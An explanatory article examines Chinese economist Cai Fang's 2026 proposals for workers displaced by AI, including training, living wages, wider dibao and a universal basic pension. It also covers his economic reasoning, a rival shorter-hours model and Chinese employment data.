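# Cai Fang's proposals for workers displaced by AI in China: training, living wages and a basic pension for all older people

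## Cai Fang's June 2026 article and what it proposes

Cai Fang is a Chinese labour economist and a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body that advises the government. On 19 June 2026, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, ran a front-page article by Cai on the jobs that artificial intelligence may destroy in China. He called for much more publicly funded training, labour institutions able to challenge algorithms, and wider social security. His proposals included moving gradually from minimum wages to living wages and paying every older person a basic pension, whether or not they had ever paid in. The newsletter Pekingnology published an English translation, *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), on 16 July.

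### The author and the newspaper

Cai is a former vice president of CASS, a post with the rank of vice-minister, and remains a CASS academician, a title reserved for its highest-ranking scholars. He also chairs the academic committee of the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, and sits on the World Bank's advisory council on jobs, according to the biographical note that opens *Cai Fang: theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026), a translation from his recent book. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, calls him one of China's top scholars of population and labour. He was asking who falls outside China's welfare system before AI entered the discussion. His earlier subjects include low fertility, the jobs lost to COVID-19 and household registration, which ties a person's access to public services to an officially recorded home.

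The Central Party School trains senior Party and government officials, so a front-page article in its newspaper, *Study Times*, reaches people who might one day have to carry out what it recommends. The editors presumably saw nothing in Cai's text that clashed with the leadership's line, but publication doesn't show that the government plans to adopt his proposals. The School's publications print plenty of scholars' advice. Zhu Yanran (2026), in *The State Council General Office Sets the Tone*, cites another *Study Times* article on AI, in which Zhou Wen of Fudan University warned that too few people were sharing in the technology's gains. In October the School's academic journal carried a paper that called for higher pensions for farmers and lower ones for civil servants, as Jia and Zhu (2026) reported in *China's Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue*.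 That paper is not good evidence that officials' pensions will fall. Cai's article is likewise a well-placed scholar's advice, and the government's own guidelines on AI and employment, Opinion No. 29, came out four months later.

Cai writes in an official style. He opens by quoting Xi Jinping, who called for action on employment, household incomes and social security when he spoke to delegates from Jiangsu province during the 2026 session of the national legislature. The quotation lends authority to the topic, but in it Xi does not mention living wages or a universal pension.

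### The diagnosis

Cai writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already perform many white-collar tasks at roughly the level of an average person. He says they have begun to displace the workers with the weakest skills, above all young people with only entry-level abilities and older workers who struggle with digital tools. As models approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, he expects job losses to spread from work that needs average skill to work that needs the highest expertise. At the same time, he expects robots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to take over manual and operational work on a large scale.

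Cai treats all this as a worse form of structural mismatch, a problem China already had, in which jobs go unfilled while people look for work because they lack the skills employers want. AI lowers the value of old skills and raises the value of new ones, so supply and demand keep falling out of balance and have to adjust again. Cai concludes that the familiar tools of retraining and job matching are the right ones, and that the state mainly needs to expand and improve them. Yet he also warns that the imbalances may be irreversible. That is hard to reconcile with his case for retraining, which helps only if the new skill keeps its value for some time.

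The article contains no employment figures. Cai concedes that AI's effect "may not appear to have fully materialised", but says that it is unfolding quietly and could become visible all at once. He sounded less alarmed in his other statements that year. He Xin (2026), in *Don't Blame AI for Every Unfilled Job and Jobless Worker*, reported an interview less than two weeks before the article appeared in which Cai said that AI was not the biggest source of shocks to employment. In October he described the present as a "brief quiet period". Firms were recruiting fewer beginner programmers, and some employers were neither hiring nor firing while they waited, but national data showed no clear damage, according to Zhang Junbin (2026), in *The "Brief Quiet Period" Is the Best Window for a Policy Response*. In November, in *Preventing an AI "Economic Singularity"* (2026), Cai wrote that China had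 so far shown no marked AI shock to jobs. The June article is best read as a forecast and an argument for acting before it comes true.

### Steering the technology

Cai's first proposal concerns the direction of research and development. AI researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make systems follow human intentions and norms. Cai applies the term to a labour-market goal. He wants developers and employers to build and use AI more to extend what workers can do than to replace them. The state would push them to do this through law, regulation and industrial policy, with rewards and penalties. He calls this the "most indispensable and urgent part" of the wider job he wants public employment services to do.

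His example of a promising path combines augmented reality, which lays digital information over what a person sees, with embodied AI, which is built into robots and other physical machines. Together they might let workers do jobs for which they would otherwise lack the skill or strength. He does not explain how an official would tell a product that helps workers from one that replaces them. The same software can often do either, depending on what the employer wants.

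Cai bases this proposal on firms' incentives. A firm that replaces workers sees the return at once, while the benefits of creating jobs often go to society at large and arrive years later. Cai thinks this gap helps explain why AI so often destroys more jobs than it creates, although in theory it could create just as many. He argues that public policy should share out the later social return in advance to encourage inventions and institutions that create jobs. This sounds like a case for subsidies, though he doesn't name any.

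### Training and job matching

Cai is more definite about training, which he wants to increase substantially in scale and intensity. He says courses should last longer and change with the technology, and governments should set no "arbitrary ceiling" on how often a worker may attend one. He reasons that new skills now go out of date so quickly that a single course is not enough for anyone, and he therefore expects training to take up a much larger share of the education system.

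Cai writes that the government should bear "the primary funding responsibility" for both formal education and lifelong training, and should treat them as essential public services for the whole population. The word "primary" would allow employers and trainees to pay some of the cost.

Cai also wants courses to go beyond teaching people to use AI or moving displaced workers into new jobs as fast as possible. He wants them to concentrate on abilities that complement AI, so that people keep some advantage as they work with it and compete against it. He does not list those abilities or give evidence that courses can teach them, though much of the proposal depends on whether they can.

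Cai also proposes that government agencies should coordinate their spending and work towards the same employment goals, and that public job centres should use data and algorithms to match people with vacancies.

### Labour institutions beyond the employer

Chinese labour law, like that of most countries, is built around the employer. Inspectors check whether a firm pays the minimum wage, unions bargain with it, and arbitrators settle its disputes with staff. Cai sees AI undermining this arrangement in two ways. Algorithms and models increasingly make decisions about workers, which traditional labour inspectors cannot examine. More people also work outside any employment relationship. A food courier, for instance, may have no employment contract while an app assigns the orders and sets the pay for each one.

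Cai argues that labour institutions need technological capabilities strong enough to challenge algorithms that break social norms, and that they must learn to anticipate changes in technology and the economy. He proposes no new agency or legal right, and does not say whether platforms would have to open their code to inspection. At a conference in October he added a reason specific to China, where labour protection and social security developed around the workplace. As more people earn a living outside a workplace, he said, the country has to find other ways to connect them to both, as Qi Ning (2026) reported in *Cai Fang: AI's Impact on Jobs Is Not Yet Obvious*.

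### Wider social security

Cai accepts that a country may need, at some stage of its development, to tie benefits closely to contributions so that the system can fund itself. That approach requires officials to decide who qualifies. He argues, as he did at greater length in *Social Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that AI makes this sorting harder and less useful because nobody can now say which degree or skills will protect a worker from displacement. He therefore wants China to lower its eligibility thresholds "significantly", though "within appropriate limits and at a measured, gradual pace". These aims are in tension, and he does not say which should take priority when money is short.

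The ideas about wages and pensions, which the translators put in their subheading, all come in one long sentence, beginning "For example", near the end of the article. Cai presents them as foreign or theoretical schemes that have counterparts in China and can serve as "reference points" for China's own system. Three of the four build on programmes that need some explanation.

The minimum living allowance, known as dibao, is China's main cash benefit for poor households. Each local government sets an income line per person. If a household's income per person is below the line, and its savings and property also pass a check, dibao makes up the difference. With a hypothetical line of 800 yuan a month, a family of three with a monthly income of 500 yuan each would receive 900 yuan a month. Cai wants dibao to reach more people and pay more, and suggests that the change could draw on universal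 basic income.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a work condition. Dibao, by contrast, depends on a means test. Cai does not propose to abolish that test, so he is not recommending a universal basic income for China. The translated sentence could mean that universal basic income is the model for all four items or only for dibao. The translators' summary links it only to dibao.

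*The minimum wage* is the lowest pay the law allows. Each province sets its own levels, usually with higher rates for its richer cities, and has a monthly rate for full-time staff and an hourly one for part-timers. It protects employees, so it generally doesn't cover couriers without a contract. A living wage is pay set by what a worker's household needs for a decent standard of living. Calculating it means working out the cost of food, housing and other necessities, then deciding how many earners share that cost. Cai proposes bringing the minimum wage "progressively" closer to a living wage. He gives no target and no method for calculating one, so a province could claim to be following his advice after quite a small increase.

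China has two main public pension schemes. Employers and workers pay into the employees' pension, and what a retired worker receives depends on past earnings and years of contribution. The resident pension is for people outside formal employment, mainly farmers. It pays from the age of 60 and has two parts. One is a flat basic pension from public funds, with a national minimum that local governments can top up. The other comes from the member's individual account, which holds personal contributions and a government subsidy. Members normally need fifteen years of contributions to qualify, though people who were already 60 when the scheme began could draw the flat part without having paid in themselves. This system leaves large gaps between groups. Retired civil servants often receive far more than retired workers from state firms, who tend to receive far more than those from private firms,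 as Yicai's editorial *Building a Fair and Unified Social Security System* (2026) complained.

Cai would make the resident pension non-contributory, paying it from public funds to people above a certain age whether or not they paid in. Taxes already cover the flat part, so the main change would be to remove the contribution record as a condition. The new pension would cover "all older people equally and unconditionally". Taken literally, that includes retired civil servants and factory workers who already have a better pension, which could make the change much larger. Cai might instead mean only the people the resident scheme serves now, but he does not say which. Of his three ideas for cash support, this one comes closest to a universal basic income, with age as the only test.

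On 18 June, the day before Cai's article appeared, Caixin's *Zheng Bingwen: Introduce a Non-Contributory Social Pension to Improve Farmers' Benefits* (2026) reported a similar plan from another scholar. Zheng, unlike Cai, specifies where the money would come from. Zheng would combine the central government money that now goes into the employees' pension, the resident pension and various allowances for the elderly, double it, and use it to fund a separate social pension.

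*Charity and corporate responsibility.* Cai's fourth proposal concerns what Chinese officials call the "third distribution", which is philanthropy and other voluntary giving, as distinct from market incomes and from taxes and benefits. He wants incentives for companies to take on new social responsibilities in the age of AI. This is the vaguest of the four proposals, and he does not say what those responsibilities would be.

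Cai gives no amount, starting date or cost estimate for any of the proposals, and names no tax or budget that would pay for them. The proposals also fit the problem less closely than the article's title, *Responding Proactively to AI's Impact on Employment*, would suggest. A programmer who loses a job at 30 would wait three decades for the pension, and would benefit from a living wage only after finding work again. Dibao could help, but only once the programmer's household was poor enough to pass the means test. Cai never mentions unemployment insurance, China's existing benefit for people who lose their jobs.

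## The economic argument behind the proposals

Cai had worked out most of the reasoning before he wrote the *Study Times* article. It appears in two academic papers from 2025 and a 2026 book, *New Trends in China's Employment*, and parts of it date from a July 2024 essay. He argues that markets will not spread AI's gains or replace the lost jobs on their own, and that public help should reach nearly everyone. His case for universal benefits depends mostly on the claim that officials can no longer tell who deserves help.

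### Why the gains do not spread by themselves

Cai starts from creative destruction, in which new products and methods drive growth by pushing out old ones. His 2025 paper on social security treats creation and destruction as a single process. Productivity rises because firms need fewer workers, weak firms close and people leave unproductive industries, and AI speeds up all of this. Blocking every job loss would also block the growth that could pay for helping the people who lose out, so Cai wants the state to protect people while allowing jobs to disappear.

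By contrast, in his other paper of that year, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Create More and Better Jobs*, Cai (2025) argues that firms can raise productivity without cutting staff. Labour productivity is output divided by labour. A workshop where ten people make 1,000 chairs can raise output per worker from 100 chairs to 125 by making the same number with eight people, or by keeping all ten and making 1,250. But the extra chairs need buyers, and China may have too few. In *Embracing AI Requires Investing in People*, Cai (2026) put household consumption at 39.9% of GDP in 2024, 8.2 percentage points below the average for upper-middle-income countries.

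The two papers are compatible if growth without job losses is possible but unreliable, which is roughly Cai's position. He wants three "breakwaters": steering the technology, improving workers' abilities, and providing social security for anyone the first two fail to protect.

Cai also rejects the idea that AI's gains will trickle down. For new jobs to outnumber the lost ones, he writes, AI has to raise productivity, the gains have to reach households as income, and households have to spend that income on new things. His wage and pension proposals are meant to ensure that the money reaches households.

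Firms will not voluntarily slow down on AI, because their partners and competitors would not slow down with them. Cai calls this a fallacy of composition, because choices that are sensible for each firm add up to a bad result for all of them. Governments make the problem worse by subsidising AI to beat other countries. In an August 2026 essay, Cai repeated that neither the developers of AI nor the firms that use it can risk falling behind.

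Competition explains why voluntary restraint fails, but not why automation would go too far, because it also pushes firms into improvements that benefit everybody. Cai's argument also needs a cost that the automating firm does not bear. He named one in 2024, when he wrote in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* that displacement by AI has "strong externalities", meaning costs that fall on outsiders. The employer saves a wage, while the worker's family and the public budget bear the loss and other firms lose a customer. Cai makes the same point about job creation in the *Study Times* article, where he says that replacing workers brings immediate returns while creating jobs benefits society later. Textbook economics would correct the gap between private and social returns with a tax on displacement or a subsidy for job creation of about the same size, but Cai never estimates that size.

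Cai has an unusual idea for reducing firms' incentive to replace workers. Comparing 118 countries and regions, he finds that as countries get richer, household consumption takes a smaller share of the economy and government spending a larger one. He reasons that if the state supplies more of what a family needs, employers can pay less for labour and have less reason to replace it. But the comparison only shows that both shares move with income. The services also need funding, and raising the money through payroll contributions would make labour more expensive. The idea also fits badly with his own wage proposal, because if cheap labour discourages automation, raising the minimum wage towards a living wage should encourage it.

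Cai hopes new jobs will come mainly from services such as care, teaching and the performing arts. The economist William Baumol observed that productivity in such work barely rises, although people want more of it as they get richer. Displaced workers already tend to move into services, usually for worse pay. Cai notes that in 2005 a worker in industry or construction produced 2.8 times as much as one in services, yet over the next two decades employment grew by 2.3% a year in services and only 1.0% in industry and construction. Most of that shift happened before chatbots existed. To make service jobs decent, Cai would tie pay less closely to what each worker produces and use productivity gains from the rest of the economy to make up the difference. In practice this probably means subsidised or public employment. Even so, Cai accepted in 2024 that such industries cannot expand for ever.

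### Who deserves help

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, distinguished residual welfare, which goes to people who prove need, from institutional welfare, which everyone receives as a right. Cai treats them as two ends of a scale, so a country's welfare system might be seven parts residual and three parts institutional. He wants China to move towards the institutional end but does not say how far, and he admits that nobody yet knows where the best point lies.

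A residual system has to find out whether a jobless person cannot get work or does not want it, because its designers are afraid of supporting idlers. Cai argues that AI makes this impossible:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which skills AI will make more valuable and which it will replace.
2. A worker who learned the wrong skill therefore made no avoidable mistake, and losing the job is not that worker's fault.
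3. Workers who understand this will sensibly keep retraining, and will sometimes wait to see what employers want before they choose a course.
4. An official cannot distinguish sensible waiting from idleness, and so cannot establish why people are out of work or whether they want a job.
5. Benefits should therefore become more universal, so that workers have room to wait and to choose wrongly.

The argument has changed little over time. In 2024 Cai wrote that officials would find it increasingly hard to tell who was "lying flat", Chinese slang for opting out of work and ambition. He made the same argument in *Study Times*, using degrees as his example.

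Cai adds a moral argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. Rawls thought they would look after the worst-off, in case they turned out to be among them. Cai also draws on the economist Joseph Stiglitz's point that people behind the veil don't know what risks they will face either. AI puts workers in a similar position, since a translator and an electrician may both be unsure whose job will go first. Both have a reason to agree now to help whichever of them loses out.

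### Insurance or a payment to everyone?

Cai has good reason to say that displaced workers are not at fault. A student who chose programming in 2020 on good advice has done nothing wrong if employers stop hiring beginners. Cai is less convincing when he moves from uncertainty about which skills will be needed to uncertainty about which people will need help. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down next year, but it can see afterwards which ones did. Similarly, when employees lose their jobs, their wages stop and their contracts end, and an office can check both without knowing whether AI was the cause.

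For employees with contracts, the argument supports better unemployment insurance more clearly than it supports paying everyone. If 50 of a town's 1,000 workers lose their jobs and the town can spend 100,000 yuan a month, it can pay each unemployed worker 2,000 yuan or every worker 100 yuan. With a universal payment, the town doesn't have to check who is unemployed, but the unemployed get very little.

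Cai's reasoning suggests how to improve unemployment insurance. A rule that makes claimants accept any available job, or ends their benefits after a few months, makes little sense if they need a year to learn a new trade. In an interview with a Chinese news site, excerpted in China Daily's *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* (2026), he said that social security should give workers enough time to upgrade their skills. They would need an income during that time. But when Cai mentions unemployment insurance in the 2025 paper, it is mainly to praise its use for job services and for supporting firms that keep their staff.

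His case is stronger for people outside regular employment. A courier who gets fewer orders from an app has not lost a job in a way officials can easily record, and a graduate who never found a first job has no lost wages to insure. Officials do struggle to establish what happened in these cases. A payment based only on low income would help, as would an unconditional one. Of Cai's proposals, wider dibao follows most directly from this, although it is also difficult to check what a household earns and owns.

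### Why pensions?

The argument about who deserves help gives little support to the universal pension. Most recipients would be past the usual working age, and officials can check a person's age far more easily than the reason for a job loss. The pension may help workers in their sixties who lose their last jobs to AI, but not younger workers.

AI could still strengthen the case for a pension that ignores contributions. If more people spend their careers moving between gigs, courses and spells without work, fewer will build up a good contribution record in the employees' pension, and such a pension would protect those without one in old age. The resident pension already does some of this because its contribution threshold is very low, which Cai praises. Removing the threshold would therefore change less than increasing the benefits, which Cai says need to rise substantially.

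Cai's stronger reasons for a better pension don't depend on forecasts about AI. China is ageing before it has become rich, benefits differ widely between groups, and older people who fear for their income spend less. For Cai, AI mainly adds the prospect of higher productivity, which would make the pension easier to afford, though he would spend some of that gain before it arrives.

Cai's wording became firmer over nine months. In September 2025 he wrote that China need not copy basic income, universal pensions or living wages wholesale, though each had useful elements. On 17 June 2026 he proposed linking each existing programme to a goal: dibao to universal basic income, the minimum wage to a living wage, and the resident pension to a non-contributory one. This helps to settle the ambiguity in the *Study Times* sentence from two days later, in which he seems to have meant basic income as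 a model for dibao alone.

### Training before and after AGI

In the introduction to his book, Cai distinguishes between the periods before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before AGI, he argues, AI destroys jobs that need less skill and creates jobs that need more, so the supply of new jobs depends on how quickly people acquire the higher skills. He writes that "in essence, higher levels of human capital are replacing lower ones", even though machines seem to be replacing workers. Human capital means people's knowledge and abilities.

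Cai expects that after AGI, AI models, agents and robots will "tend to replace all human jobs". Differences in skill between workers would stop mattering, and the return on human capital would no longer be tied to productivity. He thinks the phase before AGI is well under way and that signs of AGI's effects are beginning to appear.

Training is useful before AGI, though perhaps less than Cai hopes. He noted in 2024 that the people who get the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old jobs, and may not even belong to the same generation. After AGI, the usefulness of training is doubtful. Cai still lists human capital as one of the two main responses, alongside social protection, but says that workers would then be competing with AI and no longer with one another. If skill differences no longer matter, a course cannot give a worker much of an advantage, so his emphasis on human capital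 is hard to reconcile with his own description.

Cai proposes teaching people to do what machines do badly. In his 2024 essay he named soft skills, emotional intelligence, empathy and tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down. In November 2026 he cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that movement and social contact are hard for machines but mathematical reasoning is easy. He complained that schools concentrate on the abilities in which AI has the advantage. This is sensible advice for the years before AGI, but in Cai's account AGI comes with capable robots. After that, a human carer or musician would keep a job mainly because customers wanted a human.

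The value of a course therefore depends on how long the skill it teaches stays useful. A course that costs 12,000 yuan and adds 1,000 yuan to monthly pay covers its cost in a year. If AI takes over the skill after six months, the course recovers only half its cost. Economists disagree about how soon AI will take over workers' skills. *AI's Impact on the Economy, Institutional Design and Changes in the Economic Paradigm*, a ShanghaiTech University policy note (2026), contrasts Anton Korinek's work on AI that improves itself and sets off explosive growth with Charles Jones's "weak links" model, in which the tasks that AI cannot speed up hold back the whole economy. If Jones is right, workers who do those tasks could stay valuable for a long time.

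AI is already more capable than Cai assumed in his June *Study Times* article. His premise was that models perform many white-collar tasks at about the level of an average person. As of December, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Cai expected displacement to reach the most expert work gradually, but in some fields AI can already do that work.

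AI that does a task well still can't necessarily do a whole job. At the panel Cai joined in October, Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, said firms saw large gains in tasks such as screening CVs, but these did not add up across the business. Zhang Junbin reported that software engineers may spend only a third of their time writing code, and that people still have to check AI's output for errors. Cai's earlier phase is probably continuing mainly because firms have not yet reorganised themselves to use all that models can do.

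### What Cai said in October

Cai restated his case on 21 October 2026 at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. He spoke on a panel about where to place humans as AI reshapes the workforce, according to Sina Finance's *When AI Reshapes the Labour Market, How Should Institutions Adapt in Advance?* (2026). His main addition was the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When firms adopt a major technology, they first spend money on reorganising work and retraining staff, so productivity stalls or falls before it climbs.

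Cai worried about the dip, which he called the "short leg" of the J. A firm can cut staff at one stage of production long before the whole process becomes more efficient, so workers lose jobs while productivity does not rise. Qi Ning reported him as saying that, in a bad case, income growth slows, inequality grows, spending weakens, and the promised rise in productivity never comes. He compared this with the "Engels pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output grew but workers' wages hardly did.

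This is a better argument for acting early than the one in *Study Times*, because it explains why job losses would come before the gains that could pay for them. It also implies that funding would be harder, since the state would need the most money when AI had produced the least. In November Cai applied the J to employment as well, describing jobs as following an L and then a J, which together make a U, and said that policy should keep the time at the bottom as short as possible. He puts no dates or numbers on either curve, so they illustrate his view but do not test it.

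He made four suggestions on the panel. Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data* (2026) summarised them as equal access to AI, especially for young and older workers; guidance so that AI strengthens workers' abilities; early support for services and other sectors where demand can grow; and labour and social security systems that fit new forms of work. Qi's fuller Chinese report includes an important part of the last suggestion that the English summary leaves out. Cai again argued that welfare should become more universal because officials would find it harder to tell a personal problem from an economy-wide one.

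So Cai still made his central argument, but neither Zhang nor Qi mentions two of its best-known applications, a living wage and a non-contributory pension. Zhang reported that Cai wanted the minimum wage, dibao and labour contracts to fit new kinds of employment. Time on a panel is short, so the omissions are weak evidence that he has given up the two proposals.

Cai changed his account of which workers AI hurts first. He said AI was starting with relatively high-end jobs, and the people it displaced could only move down. In the book, AI begins with lower skills, and in June he thought the weakest workers were losing out first. Both accounts could be partly true, because a junior programmer has a high-end occupation but entry-level skills. But if AI takes the better jobs first, training loses much of its purpose, since there may be no higher-skilled job to train for.

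### A rival answer: shorter working hours

A different response comes from Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *AI's Self-Learning Ability, Employment Shocks and Statutory Working Hours*. They start from the task model of automation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Picture all the work in an economy as tasks along a line of length one, which ends at a point N. Machines do the tasks up to a boundary I, and people do the rest. With Y for total output and L for the number of workers, the wage is

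W = (Y / L) × (N − I)

or output per worker multiplied by the share of tasks that people still do. If output per worker is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, the wage is 60. When machines take over another tenth of all tasks, the share falls to 50%, and the wage stays at 60 only if output per worker rises to 120. Automation therefore pushes wages down by taking tasks and up by raising output. New tasks for people, which move N to the right, restore the share.

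Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people's advantage over machines grows as tasks become newer and more complex. If new tasks then appear as fast as machines take old ones, people keep the same share of a larger output, and wages rise. With γL and γM for the productivity of people and machines at a given task, the size of the rise depends on

ln[γL(N) / γM(N − 1)] − ln[γL(I) / γM(I)]

which compares people's advantage in the newest tasks with their advantage at the automation boundary. Bai and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears when AI can teach itself. It learns a new task faster than a worker can, and at lower cost, so the two ratios become about equal and the expression falls to zero. New tasks can keep pace with automation and wages still do not rise. If wages cannot adjust, the same reasoning applies to the number of jobs. They give the example of spotting essays written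 by ChatGPT, a new task that people had to set up but that AI would soon do better.

The result follows from the assumption, and Bai and colleagues do not measure whether people's advantage has disappeared. In their altered model, creating a new task for people lowers productivity, so it is unclear why a firm would create one. Other Chinese economists see wider gaps in the approach. Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun (2026), in *Research on China's Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that task models still cannot fully explain changes in jobs, skills and incomes, and want future models to include the decisions of firms, workers and families. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), in *How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?*, conclude from existing studies that much depends on whether firms adopt AI and how they reorganise work around it. Still, Bai and colleagues' equations describe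 something close to what Cai expects after AGI.

They reject the usual remedies, including one that Cai borrows from. A tax on AI would drive investment abroad unless all countries agreed on it. A universal basic income would cost too much, weaken the incentive to work and deprive people of the purpose they find in a job. They also think targeted income support would be hard to run in populous developing countries with incomplete welfare systems. They propose shortening the legal working week instead. If AI cuts the total hours employers need by a tenth, reducing the week from 40 hours to 36 could in principle keep everyone employed.

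Employers might respond by paying existing staff overtime. Bai and colleagues compare the cost of doing so with the cost of hiring, and their formula reduces to a simple rule. Hiring is cheaper when

(θ − 1) × w × Hs > b

where θ is the overtime rate as a multiple of normal pay, w the hourly wage, Hs the new legal hours and b the fixed cost of employing one more person, including recruitment, training and social insurance. At time and a half, a firm hires only if that fixed cost is less than half a worker's normal pay over the same period. This is why Bai and colleagues also want dearer overtime, strict limits on it and lower hiring costs. They would introduce the change by law, industry by industry, and raise hourly pay so that workers' incomes hold up.

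The plan's calculation treats workers as interchangeable, but an unemployed cashier cannot take over four hours of an engineer's week. Legal limits on working hours also do little for couriers without contracts, who are among the workers Cai most wants to reach. Higher hourly pay gives firms another reason to automate. Bai and colleagues count that as a benefit because it encourages innovation, but it works against the aim of saving jobs. They cite four-day-week trials in Spain and Britain, and admit that the details need much more empirical research.

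Shorter hours at full weekly pay would also transfer income from employers to workers, just as Cai's benefits would transfer it from taxpayers. If AI kept reducing the need for labour, hourly pay would have to keep rising to maintain weekly income, and wages would depend less and less on what each worker produced. Cai would separate pay from productivity in much the same way, but he would leave most of the redistribution to the state.

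## What employment data show about AI and Chinese jobs

Cai gave no employment figures in *Study Times*, but in his 2025 paper on social security he estimated that Chinese towns and cities gained 167 million jobs between 2012 and 2024 and lost 53.44 million, a net gain of about 113 million. He concluded that job creation and destruction were now roughly in balance and that destruction would inevitably come to dominate as AI spread, but his figures, though easy to check, are weaker evidence than they seem.

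### Cai's count of jobs gained and lost

Cai estimates job losses from two official series. He takes "new urban jobs", a total that the government announces every year, subtracts the rise in the number of people working in towns and cities, and treats the difference as jobs destroyed. In 2024 officials counted 12.56 million new urban jobs, but urban employment rose by only 3.13 million, so his method gives 9.43 million jobs destroyed.

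The National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué on the 2025 National Economic and Social Development* reported 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025 and 475.35 million people in urban work at the end of the year. But *China: Employed Persons in Urban Areas* (2026), from the data service TrendForce, puts the year's increase in urban employment at 1.90 million.

| Millions | New urban jobs | Rise in urban employment | "Destruction" by Cai's method |
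|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2024 | 167 | about 113 | 53.44 |
| 2023 | 12.44 | 11.01 | 1.43 |
| 2024 | 12.56 | 3.13 | 9.43 |
| 2025 | 12.67 | 1.90 | 10.77 |

From 2012 to 2024, job destruction was about a third of job creation, so the two were not in balance. Cai writes that creation still exceeded destruction overall, but then says that this phase has ended. The latest years support that claim better, since destruction reached 75% of creation in 2024 and 85% in 2025. But it was only 11% in 2023, and a single pandemic year, 2022, accounts for 38% of all the destruction he finds.

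The definition of "new urban jobs" is also a problem. The bureau's notes to the communiqué define it as the number of people newly employed in towns and cities minus natural attrition, which normally means retirement and death. Retirements have therefore already been subtracted, so they can't explain the whole gap, but officials can subtract only the departures they record. A migrant builder who goes home to the village at 60 may never file retirement papers, and Cai's method would then count one destroyed job. There could be many such cases. The population aged 60 and over grew by 13.07 million in 2025, more than that year's entire gap, according to Wang Pingping (2026), head of the bureau's population and employment department.

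The series also counts people who start work, even when no employer has added a post. A waiter who loses one job in March and finds another in May may count as a new urban job. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security's *Main Human Resources and Social Security Statistics for 2024* (2024) lists 4.36 million new urban jobs between January and April, and 1.63 million registered unemployed people who found work again in the same months. If the larger figure includes these people, as the definition seems to allow, they account for more than a third of the new urban jobs.

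The bureau's yearbook uses a different definition for urban employment, counting anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. A factory worker who loses a full-time job and delivers meals on Saturdays is therefore still counted as employed.

The two series sometimes give impossible results when combined. In every year from 2000 to 2012, urban employment grew by more than the official number of new jobs, with the excess totalling 15.58 million. That couldn't happen if the official number covered every job created. Urbanisation is a likely reason, because when a township becomes part of a city, its workers join the urban total without anyone getting a new job. The result for 2023 implies that only about three in every thousand urban jobs disappeared that year, which is implausibly low given how often shops and factories close. Cai admits that the definitions have changed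 and says he is interested only in the general trend.

Even an accurate count of lost jobs would not identify the cause. About 80% of the job destruction Cai describes took place before 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Cai has older kinds of automation in mind rather than AI, and he has better evidence for them. Between the economic censuses of 2008 and 2023, assets per industrial worker rose from 394,000 yuan to 1.759 million, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, employment in registered organisations grew by 52.4%, while manufacturing employment fell by 0.5%. Machinery and the growth of services probably explain part of that difference, but we can learn little from it about what language models will do to office work.

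### Unemployment by age

The overall unemployment rate shows no AI shock. It was 5.1% in urban areas in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The average for the first ten months was 5.2%, the same as a year earlier and below the government's ceiling of about 5.5%. For people aged 30 to 59, the rate had stayed at 3.9% for four months.

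Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October the rate was 17.2% for ages 16 to 24 and 7.3% for ages 25 to 29, according to TMTPost's *Statistics Bureau Publishes October 2026 Unemployment Rates by Age Group* (2026). These are shares of the people who have work or are looking for it, and the youth rate excludes students, according to EconoTimes' *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18% as Some in Dali Seek Work* (2026). The youth rate also excludes young people who have stopped looking for work.

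The youth unemployment rate had been even higher in the summer, at 18.9% in August, before falling to 18% in September, according to Now Finance's *Urban Unemployment Rate for Ages 16 to 24 Falls to 18% in September* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, linked the peak to graduates entering the labour market. The rate rises every summer, and its 1.7-point fall from August to October also fits the academic calendar, so AI can't have caused a swing that fast.

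The number of graduates has also grown each year. Experts quoted in *Nation creates 12.1 million new urban jobs in Jan-Nov* (Li Lei, 2025) pointed to a record number of college graduates and to economic pressure from abroad. A longer-running cause of youth unemployment is that universities expanded faster than the economy created graduate-level jobs. AI could be a further cause, but youth unemployment would be high without it.

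Working hours also give little sign that employers need less labour overall. Enterprise employees worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in September, slightly more than in August. But employees can work long hours even when there are few openings for newcomers, particularly if firms are waiting to see what AI can do before they hire.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need unemployment rates by occupation as well as age. If the rate rose much faster for young accountants and programmers than for young cooks and electricians, AI would be a plausible cause. The published figures don't allow that comparison. They are also nearly useless for testing Cai's claim about older workers, because the 30–59 group combines 35-year-old engineers with 58-year-old warehouse staff.

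### Which jobs AI could do

Economists have tried to get round this by estimating how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which they call the occupation's exposure. They typically break a job into tasks, score each task for how well AI could perform it, and average the scores. Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day drafting letters (scored 0.8), 30% checking figures (0.5) and 20% meeting visitors (0.1). Weighted by time, the clerk's exposure is 0.57.

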